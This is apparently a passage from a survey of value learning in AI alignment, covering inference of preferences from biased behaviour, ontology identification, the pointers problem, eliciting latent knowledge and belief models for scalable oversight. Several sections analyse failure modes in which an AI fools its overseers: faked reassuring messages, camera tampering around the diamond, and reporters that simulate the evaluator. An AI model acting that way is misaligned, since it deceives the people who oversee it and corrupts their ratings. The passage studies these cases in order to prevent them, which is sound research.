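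### Learning the biases from data

Programmers who don't know Ana's biases could try to have the system learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests this idea by training a differentiable planner instead of writing down a decision model. The planner is a program that turns a reward function into behaviour, and a standard training method can adjust its internal numbers until that behaviour matches the demonstrations. In principle, the planner could learn to be short-sighted or averse to risk without anyone naming those biases.

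The paper reports that learning the planner could give better reward functions than assuming the wrong bias, but a differentiable planner only approximates good planning, and the loss from replacing an exact planner with it was much larger than the gain. The paper concludes that, for the foreseeable future, systems need a middle ground between learning flexibly and relying on what we already know about human biases. Hong and colleagues describe the approach as learning from demonstrations across similar tasks, and say the paper concludes that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

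Better planners might shrink the approximation loss, but the need for prior knowledge is harder to remove. This is because, if a planner can represent any bias, the demonstrations may fit a biased operator and an unbiased operator with different preferences equally well.

Other attempts learn something narrower, such as a person's mistaken idea of how the world responds to her actions. Hong and colleagues cite work on this by Reddy and colleagues from 2018 and 2020. Someone who steers a lander badly may have the right goal but misunderstand the controls, and learning what she misunderstood improved the inferred reward. The researchers chose the kind of mistake in advance and used the data only to work out its details. Similarly, in Giles and Chan's simulations, knowing that the person was learning mattered more than knowing exactly how she learned.

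### Simple or flexible

A simple decision model has errors that we can study in advance. We know that the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β, that it can fail badly if γ is wrong, and that it will undervalue whatever Ana puts off. A flexible model fits her behaviour better, but it narrows down her preferences less. Let v be the real value of the later reward and δ the share of it that she takes into account. If the learner has to work out v, δ and β together, a waiting rate of 27 per cent tells it only that

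β · (δ·v − 6) = −1.

Fixing β = 1 and δ = 1 gives v = 5, which is wrong. If β and δ are left free, the equation allows v = 10 with δ = ½, v = 20 with δ = ¼, and many other combinations. These include the true answer, but the equation gives no reason to prefer it. Choices with other delays would narrow the range in this example, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that, in general, behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to determine both biases and preferences.

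The system can assign probabilities to several combinations instead of committing to one. Suppose it considers only the two readings with β = 1, and gives probability p to the one in which Ana halves delayed rewards and 1 − p to the one in which she has no bias. It then values the later reward at 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, so it should wait on her behalf if p is above 0.2. This is much safer than assuming she has no bias, but the decision depends on p. Another thousand choices between 6 now and 10 later wouldn't change p, because both readings predict that she will wait 27 per cent of the time.

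## Why accurate prediction does not determine preferences

The learner in the last example predicted exactly how often Ana waits, but it couldn't tell whether she was biased. It had watched only one kind of choice. With a perfect M, the system would know what Ana would do in every situation she could face, but Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that even this would not determine her preferences.

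### Three explanations for a cup of tea

The model of a person has two parts: a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, so it serves as a decision model. The system is given the person's whole policy π and has to split it into a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π.

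Ana is at a counter that serves tea and coffee, and she takes tea. At least three splits fit.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Reflex: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

An assistant that believed the rational version would bring Ana tea. One that believed the anti-rational version would keep tea away from her, and one that believed the reflex version would have no reason to do either. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is another action that all three versions predict. In the anti-rational version, for example, she says "I like tea" because she hates saying it.

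We can count the possibilities if we allow only three reward functions: she prefers tea, she prefers coffee, or she doesn't care. A planner assigns either tea or coffee to each reward function, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 8 × 3 = 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Seeing her take tea eliminates 12 pairs and leaves four for each reward function, so if all the pairs were equally likely beforehand, the three reward functions are still equally likely afterwards.

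Mindermann and Armstrong proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner that ignores its input and always returns Ana's policy does this for every reward function. They see the result as a case of David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

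Observing Ana in more situations would resolve some of the ambiguity described in earlier sections. If she always goes to the nearest of four cafés, her choice when that café is closed would give some information about her preferences among the others. But reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the predicted behaviour the same in every situation, so further observations can't distinguish the reversed pair from the original.

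Acting cautiously can't rule out a large loss either. If tea is worth 1 to Ana and coffee −1, or the other way round, an assistant that always brings tea risks a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, which is the lowest limit any policy can guarantee. Mindermann and Armstrong take a general version of this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

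### Accuracy and mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the difficulty informally in his 2015 essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version because real learners have neither the table nor the computing power.

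He argued that learning a person's preferences is still hard because people make mistakes. A system that only has to match Ana can copy her, but one that is supposed to do better has to know which parts of her behaviour are errors. Suppose she loses her queen by mistake in a game of chess. A perfect predictor predicts the blunder as well as it predicts her good moves, and labelling the move a blunder wouldn't improve its prediction. Models are usually trained by rewarding accurate predictions, so they get no extra reward for correctly separating aims from errors.

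### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists constantly face data that fit many theories, and they deal with this partly by preferring simple ones. That preference does not rule out absurd explanations of Ana's behaviour, although the anti-rational Ana seems needlessly complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit.

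One pair combines a reward function that is always zero with a reflex planner that has Ana's whole policy built in. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what Ana does and 0 for anything else. The last pair reverses both signs, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is -1 for doing what Ana does and 0 for anything else. Each pair can be written as Ana's policy plus a few lines of code.

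No pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. If a short account of her preferences and biases, such as "she likes tea and is impatient", generates the whole policy, then the policy also has a description far shorter than a list of everything she does, and so do the absurd pairs.

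Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and the code that turns it into an absurd pair takes another 200. A reasonable pair must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. If that takes another 10,000 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability of an explanation, the absurd pair is 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ times as probable as the reasonable one.

The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol "0", so Mindermann and Armstrong restrict the result to languages that can briefly express operations such as "take the largest" or "reverse the sign". They also argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it needs more detail. For example, in experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected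 what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind if the questions are asked in a different order.

If they are wrong about this, simplicity still doesn't pick out the reasonable pair. The absurd pairs are within a few bits of the minimum, so the reasonable pair could be simpler by at most that much. Its reversal, in which Ana is wrong about everything and wants the opposite, would be just as close.

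Counting running time as well as length doesn't change the result because, as Mindermann and Armstrong point out, a reflex planner runs about as fast as the policy it contains. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but it would allow others, such as a pair whose planner is reflexive in some situations and greedy in the rest.

People still manage to judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they didn't learn from observation alone. The Boltzmann model makes one such assumption, that better options are more likely to be chosen. Kosoy's formula also makes one, under which Ana counts as having a goal only to the extent that she does better at it than random policies would.

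Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to exclude the anti-rational Ana. But that assumption doesn't settle whether Ana's halving of delayed rewards is a bias or a preference, because she could do better than chance over all her choices on either reading. The theorem uses absurd cases because they make the proof simple, but the practical difficulty comes from explanations that sound sensible and attribute different preferences to the same person.

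### Situations nobody has observed

A real system also has to use Ana's past behaviour to predict what she would do in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far an observer can do this for an AI agent. The mathematics applies to anything that maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how often each one works for its current patients. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. They construct two models of the disease that the AI might have learned, both of which fit the existing records perfectly. In one model, treatment A would work for 20 per cent of patients taking the second drug and treatment B for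 80 per cent. In the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. An observer who has only the records can't tell which treatment the AI would choose for these patients.

The records still narrow the possible range of B's advantage over A, in the AI's estimation, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. If the lower limit were above zero, the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A, and Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for this. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range further. But if the observer knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, the observer can't use the records to rule out any choice.

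These limits assume that the agent has accurate beliefs about what its actions do in the familiar environment, that it chooses optimally, and that the observer can see its utility. But the system is still trying to find Ana's utility. Bellot and colleagues show that the range goes back to −1 to 1 if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the measured outcome. If the agent counts a good measured outcome as good at least 90 per cent of the time, the lower limit on B's advantage is −0.64. The system therefore can't first predict Ana's behaviour in new situations from her record and then infer her preferences from the predictions, because the predictions already depend on an assumption about her preferences.

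A model of her brain could make those predictions from biology instead, and it would also contain more information than her behaviour does.

### Looking inside

In a poker example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice holds a hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. Two opposite goals could lead her to do this. She may want to win money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose.

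Her algorithm would show the difference. One version calculates a chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other calculates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This comparison works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nobody has named the variables in a brain the way programmers name those in a program. Philosophers call the task of connecting internal symbols to what they stand for *symbol grounding*.

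Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of essays on value learning, doubts that a system trained only to predict would have variables that represent human values. He argues that values appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Lower-level descriptions are more accurate, so with enough data and computing power, training for accuracy would push the model towards biology or physics. Ana's wish to stay healthy would then be in the model only as a pattern among cells. Steiner also considers adding text to the sensory training data, so that programmers could pick out a concept by typing its name. He expects this to fail too, once the system no longer divides up the world as people do.

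One reader objected that knowing the level below our values should help the system express them. The reader added that different brains represent concepts differently, yet travellers can learn what people in another country care about. Steiner replied that the choice of level affects how a value extends to new cases. Today, keeping Ana healthy and keeping her organs in their present state are nearly the same. If medicine could replace organs with machines, someone who wanted to be healthy might accept the replacement, but someone who wanted to preserve those organs would not.

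Steiner's argument is strongest for a system with almost unlimited resources. A more limited system benefits from keeping concepts such as "healthy", because using them takes far fewer resources than describing every cell. Steiner allows that there may be some way to make the text approach work in practice, and neither side offers an experiment.

### Reading preferences from mental models

Armstrong responded to the theorem in 2019 with a research agenda that begins with the normative assumption that preferences are certain features of a person's mental models. He writes that nothing in the universe forces us to choose this assumption. The theorem doesn't apply, because two people who behave identically could have different mental models.

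The basic unit is a *partial preference*, which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Ana has only a few of these in mind at any time. To get more, the system works out how she would answer short hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. It then has to determine what the terms in her answers refer to. Armstrong proposes finding internal variables that predict external facts, and using the web of ideas Ana associates with each term. Finally, the system extends the partial preferences to cases she has never considered, weights them and adds them up.

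Some of the preferences are about other preferences, and these adjust the weights. Suppose Ana's liking for the taste of coffee has a weight of 2 and her wish to sleep well, which favours tea, has a weight of 1.5, so coffee ranks higher. But she also wishes she gave more weight to her health. If this wish increases the weight on sleep by a fifth, to 1.8, coffee still ranks higher, but if the increase is a half, to 2.25, tea ranks higher. The designers have to choose how much such wishes count.

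Armstrong accepts that there are many such choices and hopes that most of them don't matter much, as long as the result avoids disasters. He expects that including all of a person's preferences will give some protection, since a strong preference against killing everyone would count against any combination that led to that outcome. This protection depends on the system having learned that preference correctly. Another reader gave the example of valuing positive conscious experience and asked how the system could identify which physical objects have it. Armstrong replied that this is a symbol grounding problem and agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve it.

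A different critic pointed out that when one person thinks about another, her brain contains a small model of that person and their preferences. Ana's model of her coffee-loving friend includes a preference for coffee, and if the system mistakes that preference for Ana's own, it will bring her the wrong drink. The designers therefore also need a rule for which models in her head represent her own wishes. The critic doubted that neuroscience could provide the necessary data within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach than about the alternatives. Armstrong put the chance that the agenda could lead to a safe AI at a little over 10 per cent.

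### Reading preferences from brain states

June Ku's proposal, Metaethical AI, also relies on what happens inside the head, but it doesn't start from particular thoughts. Ku holds that a physical state counts as a belief or a desire if it plays the right role in the system it belongs to. To define that role, Ku combines the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation with Dennett's idea of explaining a system as a rational agent. Ana's desires are then the states that play the role of desires in the best such explanation of her brain.

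Ku must assume that the definition of "best explanation" is right. If it favours the wrong explanation, the system will get Ana's desires wrong, and more data about her brain would not correct the error. Ku intends the definition as a standard for the AI to aim at, and expects a practical version to estimate Ana's desires from ordinary evidence about people.

A critic objected that the brain alone isn't enough, because the same thermostat seems to aim at opposite things depending on whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that such simple systems refer only to their own sensory states. A person can refer to the outside world because her reasoning makes more sense if we interpret some of her thoughts as about the causes of what she senses. This fits the example of Ana's friend in hiding.

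The critic then asked who the explanation would be better for. Someone who could calculate the motion of every particle in Ana's brain would predict her perfectly without mentioning desires, so an explanation that includes them is better only for a reasoner with limits like ours. Ku's method therefore also requires choosing how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

### Values as concepts that feel good or bad

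*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) bases its definition of human values on psychology. In one experiment, three-year-olds could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the treats from the tray they did not point to. Many pointed to the five, although they understood the rule. If we read preferences directly from choices, we would conclude that these children preferred fewer treats. If they wanted more, they acted against their own preferences, so the anti-rational planner is sometimes the right model.

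Sotala distinguishes, as reinforcement learning does, between the reward an experience provides at the time and the value of a situation, which is the reward someone can expect to follow from it. Sotala proposes that the brain groups situations that have led to reward into concepts and attaches positive or negative feelings to them, and that these concepts are the person's values. A value learner would find out what rewards Ana, map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes.

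The definition requires a choice between wanting and liking, which depend on separate brain processes. People can crave things they don't enjoy. Sotala chooses liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion, and calls this a preliminary conjecture. This choice works well for the smoker who gets no pleasure from cigarettes. But if Ana dislikes every minute of sitting with a dying relative, a system that counted only liking could conclude that she would be better off elsewhere.

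Sotala says the account doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires and isn't specific enough to make new predictions. Its advantage over a list of choices is that it includes the reasons for them. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to any height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the upper air public, presumably because landowners lost little that they cared about. A system given only the fact that people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have inferred that they would accept the change.

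### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025) also discusses the gap between recorded choices and new situations in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, although he has never met the man or seen how he behaves around scorpions. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

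In his account, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference that o makes to other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where Impact(o, x) is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, minus the same quantity if it doesn't. Suppose a woman called Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes that vaccination would reduce her risk from 20 per cent to 5. The vaccination is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if she gets nothing out of the injection itself. An ordinary reward learner that sees her get vaccinated may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding, and might arrange injections that do nothing for her health.

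This helps the system extend values it already has, but it doesn't get around the theorem. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people derive some values from others by roughly rational means, and that the learner knows what they believe. If Miriam were anti-rational, the same vaccination would be evidence that she wants the flu. An error in a basic value would also spread to everything the system derives from it. He leaves open what the system should do when a derived value depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless. Under Armstrong's agenda, by contrast, if someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the system should serve the wish to be happy and respected.

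### Whether there is a utility function to find

All four proposals treat preferences as something a good enough method could locate or construct. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner argues that the collection of atoms we call a person has no "One True Utility Function". We can describe a person as having desires only at a suitable level of abstraction, and no single level is the true one.

Steiner's example is wanting to go to the gym. This desire makes sense only in a description of the world that contains a person, a gym and the act of going there, and it isn't directed at any arrangement of atoms. The system therefore has to model much of the world as the person sees it. It could try to translate that model into a utility function over complete histories of the world, but Steiner thinks the function would be too large to build or use. In practice, the system would have to keep using its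 abstract model of the person while it planned. He concludes that we shouldn't expect to find a separate object called "human values" that could be plugged into a planner. In Soares's design, E is supposed to return such an object.

Armstrong accepts much of this, and says it is partly why he talks about synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. He still wants a utility function because it tends to stay stable when a system modifies itself, while a less consistent set of preferences might drift. Ku disagrees with Steiner's starting point, arguing that if a desire is a physical state that plays a certain role, then desires are as real as anything else made of atoms.

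Even if Steiner is right, some normative assumptions could still be better than others. Ana could object to the way a system models her, and the designers could aim for a model that she would accept. But they could no longer call a model bad because it missed her true utility function, so they would need another standard.

Kosoy's comparison with the sun's centre of mass holds for Ana when reasonable models of her give nearly the same answer. But the later reward is worth 5 under one interpretation of her impatience and 10 under the other, so whether the system should take the 6 depends on which interpretation it uses.

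## Keeping the preferences when the world model changes

Suppose the programmers have chosen their normative assumptions, and the extraction rule E returns a utility function that Ana would accept as hers. That function still assigns utilities to outcomes described in some ontology. Ana thinks in terms of friends, cafés and messages, while the system's world model M uses different concepts, which change as the system learns.

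Soares illustrates the difficulty with the goal of producing diamond, which is much simpler than any of Ana's goals. The programmers use an atomic model of physics and rate an outcome by how many of its carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms. They inspect the system's first world model to see how it represents atoms, and write a tool that picks them out. Then the system learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon and gives every outcome a score of zero.

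The system would still act. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.999999 to nuclear physics and the remaining millionth to a world in which carbon atoms are fundamental. All plans score zero under nuclear physics, so the system will choose the plan that makes the most diamond in the other world, which it is almost certain doesn't exist.

The system should instead work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms. The general task of finding what an old ontology's terms refer to in a new or different ontology is called *ontology identification*. Soares suggested that the system could keep the labelled examples and work out again what the programmers had labelled whenever it adopts a better model. He thought this approach was promising but needed new ideas.

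### A map between two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the problem and proposed a method for solving it. De Blanc first rejects a way around the problem, which is to build a system that rates only its own observations. Such a system never has to translate anything, because its sensors stay the same when its theories change. But the people who build a system care about its effects on the world, and observations are only a proxy for those. Ana would object in the same way to a system that rated only the reports about her friend.

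His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the system acts, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives an observation. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, with one column per current state. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

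The translation is a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state j then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ · U₀(i).

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To get this, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. (Despite the notation, it needn't be a true inverse.) We can then predict the effect of an action in the new model by a detour: translate the state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the detour agrees with the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about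 observations. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. (This version follows his explanation in words. The formula printed in the paper has extra factors in the two observation terms, which make the sizes of the matrices incompatible.)

He tested the method on a corridor. The system believes that the corridor has four cells, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

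| Old cell | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old end cells map to the new end cells, so the goal is still to stand at the right end. The new middle cell resembles the two old middle cells about equally. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the new fourth cell would be worth 1 and the new middle cell 0.496.

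De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors. The method also has problems unrelated to size, as a much smaller example shows.

### A captured friend who is half safe

Ana's model of her hidden friend has two states, "friend safe" (worth 1) and "friend not safe" (worth 0). The system has a better model with three states: "safe in hiding", "captured", and "captured, with faked messages". It has to work out what the third state is worth.

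In Ana's model, the friend's condition stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.99. A reassuring message arrives with probability 0.99 if the friend is safe and 0.01 if not. The first two states of the new model behave exactly the same way, so φ and φ⁻¹ can match them to Ana's two states. In the third state, a reassuring message also arrives with probability 0.99. But the captors soon stop bothering with such messages, so the next day the friend is in the plain "captured" state with probability 0.99 and safe with probability 0.01.

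The third state's messages are exactly like those of "friend safe", so matching it to "friend not safe" would add 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5, to the observation terms. But what happens to the friend is exactly as in "friend not safe", so matching it to "friend safe" would add the same 4.5 to the transition terms. With the other matches held fixed, the formula gives a lower total when the third state is matched half to each. This adds only 0.64 to each kind of term, or about 1.3 in total.

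| What the fit takes into account | Value of "captured, with faked messages" |
|---|---|
| Only what Ana observes | 1 |
| Only what happens to the friend | 0 |
| Both, with one action available | 0.5 |
| Both, with four actions available | 0.2 |

The last row comes from summing over actions. Each extra action that leaves these transitions unchanged adds another transition term but no observation term, so with k such actions the third state is worth 1/(k + 1). How bad it is for the friend to be captured would then depend on how many buttons the system has.

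If Ana values her friend's safety at 100 and the extra comfort at 5, then under the first row, abandoning the friend and faking the messages beats the alternative by 105 to 100. The other rows avoid this result, but only the second gives the answer Ana would give. De Blanc's criterion can't select the second row, because nothing in the two models shows that she cares about what happens to the friend and that the messages are her evidence of it.

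### What Ana's concepts point to

John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People's values depend mostly on *latent variables*, the parts of a person's model of the world that she infers rather than observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, since the eye receives only light. A person cares about the true states of these variables, not her estimates of them. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and what "correspond" means.

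The problem arises even in Wentworth's setup, which assumes an ideal reasoner who has no biases and decides by a textbook method. If the system plans with Ana's world model, it will make her factual mistakes, but if it plans with its own, the variables her utility function needs may not be defined.

Her behaviour doesn't help much, because it depends only on her estimates. She may also care about people whose happiness she will never affect, but none of her choices will show it, and she may never think about them individually.

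Asking the operator to compare outcomes can also mislead the system. In one of Wentworth's examples, a system shows a person pictures from possible worlds. In some of those worlds, a genocide is happening in an obscure country. The person notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the system learns to prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank the system's actions instead would work only if she could foresee their consequences. She may not even have the concepts to describe those consequences, just as people before modern biology had no concepts for genetic engineering.

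Wentworth doesn't think the problem can always be solved, but he thinks at least some latent variables correspond to structures in the world. The concept of a tree, for example, corresponds to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and we can learn something about other trees by studying one. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this pattern, because it would help the alien make predictions too.

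### A translator that reports what Ana would believe

Programmers could train a map such as φ instead of writing it down. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how that could go wrong. In its example, an AI runs a building that protects a diamond from thieves. Its predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and judge whether it looks good. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look fine. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere. So the programmers add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

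People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter do well on those. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The *direct translator* computes the person's variables from the predictor's. For example, the person may have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond, then checks which of the person's values matches its location. The *human simulator* instead uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

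The two reporters give the same answers on every training case that people judge correctly. When people make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake. Its answer about Ana's friend would be "safe" whenever the faked messages were good enough to fool her, as in the first row of the table above.

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would favour the translator over the simulator. Penalising complexity may work when the predictor's concepts are close to the person's, because the simulator has to contain the person's whole model, while the translator needs only a definition for each concept. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's concepts get further from the person's. With enough layers between the two sets of concepts, such as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator,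 whose size doesn't change.

Penalising computation has a similar weakness. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, just looking at the relevant ones could take more computation than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The training data would have to contain inference problems hard enough that the simulator needs a lot of computation, and they leave finding such data to further research.

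Another option is to penalise reporters that depend on whatever the predictor computes last. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. A translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but a simulator needs the whole video, including the rip. Christiano and colleagues conclude that such penalties make simulation harder but do not rule it out.

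People could also try to learn the predictor's model themselves. Imitative generalisation searches for the change to a person's own model that would most improve their predictions. The person could then use the improved model to label the cases that used to fool them. But the best model might drop familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber", and it is unclear how anyone could then use it to answer a question about diamonds.

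These worst-case arguments show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues think a clean mismatch between levels of physics, like the one in Soares's example, is a useful picture but not very likely. They worry more about networks whose concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours, and may not be anything we would call concepts. They were very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty was due to ontology identification, and said it could be 50 per cent or 5 per cent.

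### Interpreting ratings through the evaluator's beliefs

If Ana's ratings follow her beliefs, the learner can model those beliefs and treat each rating as a judgment of what she thought had happened. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues represented beliefs as probabilities over complete sequences of events, which nobody really has in mind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces those probabilities with a list of features and works out when the wrong list is still good enough for the learner.

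Each course of events ξ has a strength λ(ξ) for every feature. The evaluator receives an observation o and believes that the features have strengths ε(o). She attaches a reward R to each feature, so the true value of the course of events and her rating of the observation are

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ) · R and rating(o) = Σ ε(o) · R,

with both sums running over the features. The same R appears in both, and this is what lets the learner get from one to the other.

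Take the two plans for Ana's friend, with the features "friend safe" and "extra comfort".

| Plan | What happens | What Ana believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the friend to safety | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0) | 99 |
| Abandon the friend, report success | (0, 1) | (0.99, 1) | 104 |

A learner that attaches the ratings to what happens will choose the second plan. A learner that attaches them to what Ana believes can solve 0.99 × R(safe) = 99 to get R(safe) = 100, then use the difference between the ratings to get R(comfort) = 5. When it applies these rewards to what happens, the first plan is worth 100 and the second is worth 5.

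Some sets of ratings are not enough to determine G. Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as the set of changes to G that would leave every rating the same, and call a belief model *complete* if no such change exists. They prove that a model is complete if the feature strengths of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the strengths the evaluator believed in when she gave her ratings. If the learner knows nothing about R in advance, this condition is also necessary. Ana's two beliefs satisfy it because (1, 0) is (0.99, 0) divided by 0.99, and (0, 1) is the second belief minus the first.

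In an example where the condition fails, someone rates computer code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four pieces of code she sees has a vulnerability, but she misses it. Since she never believes that a vulnerability is present, her ratings fit any reward for vulnerabilities, including a large positive one. The ambiguity disappears if she also sees a piece of code whose vulnerability she notices. She can still miss the first one, as long as the learner knows that she missed it. The evaluator therefore has to recognise each kind of problem at least once, but she doesn't have to understand everything she rates.

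### When an inexact belief model is enough

The learner won't know Ana's real list of features. To handle this, Lang and Forré define one belief model as *covering* another if, for every reward the second allows, the first has a reward that gives the same value to every course of events and the same rating to every observation. They prove that if a model covers the true one and is complete, any reward in it that reproduces the evaluator's ratings gives the correct values. With such a model, the learner can be right about what Ana wants even if its features are wrong.

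The system's three states for the friend cover Ana's two. Whatever "friend safe" is worth to her, the system can give that reward to "safe in hiding" and zero to the other two. But the extra detail can add ambiguity, because a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one. When Ana reads a message, she thinks her friend is probably safe and possibly captured. It never occurs to her that someone may be faking the messages, so her ratings don't constrain the reward for the third state at all. To determine that reward, the system would have to add what it already knows, that she draws no distinction between the two kinds of capture, or get her rating of a case in which she finds out about the fakes.

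One model covers another if a *linear ontology translation* exists between them, even if nobody has found it. The translation is a linear function that turns the learner's features into the person's, both for what happens and for what she believes. Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large pretrained AI model as the learner's features. The programmers would fit a linear reward function to the activations the model produces when given only what the evaluator saw, then apply the same function to the activations it produces when given everything.

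This is also a way to carry out Soares's suggestion about keeping the labels. When a new model replaces the old one, the programmers can keep Ana's ratings and the observations they were based on, and fit a new reward function to the new model's activations.

The proposal works most naturally when the evaluator lacks information, such as what happened behind a door, because the AI model then lacks the same information. If she sees everything but doesn't understand it, the programmers need activations that reflect her misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model imitating an evaluator may still represent the truth internally, and the reward function would then be fitted to something she never believed.

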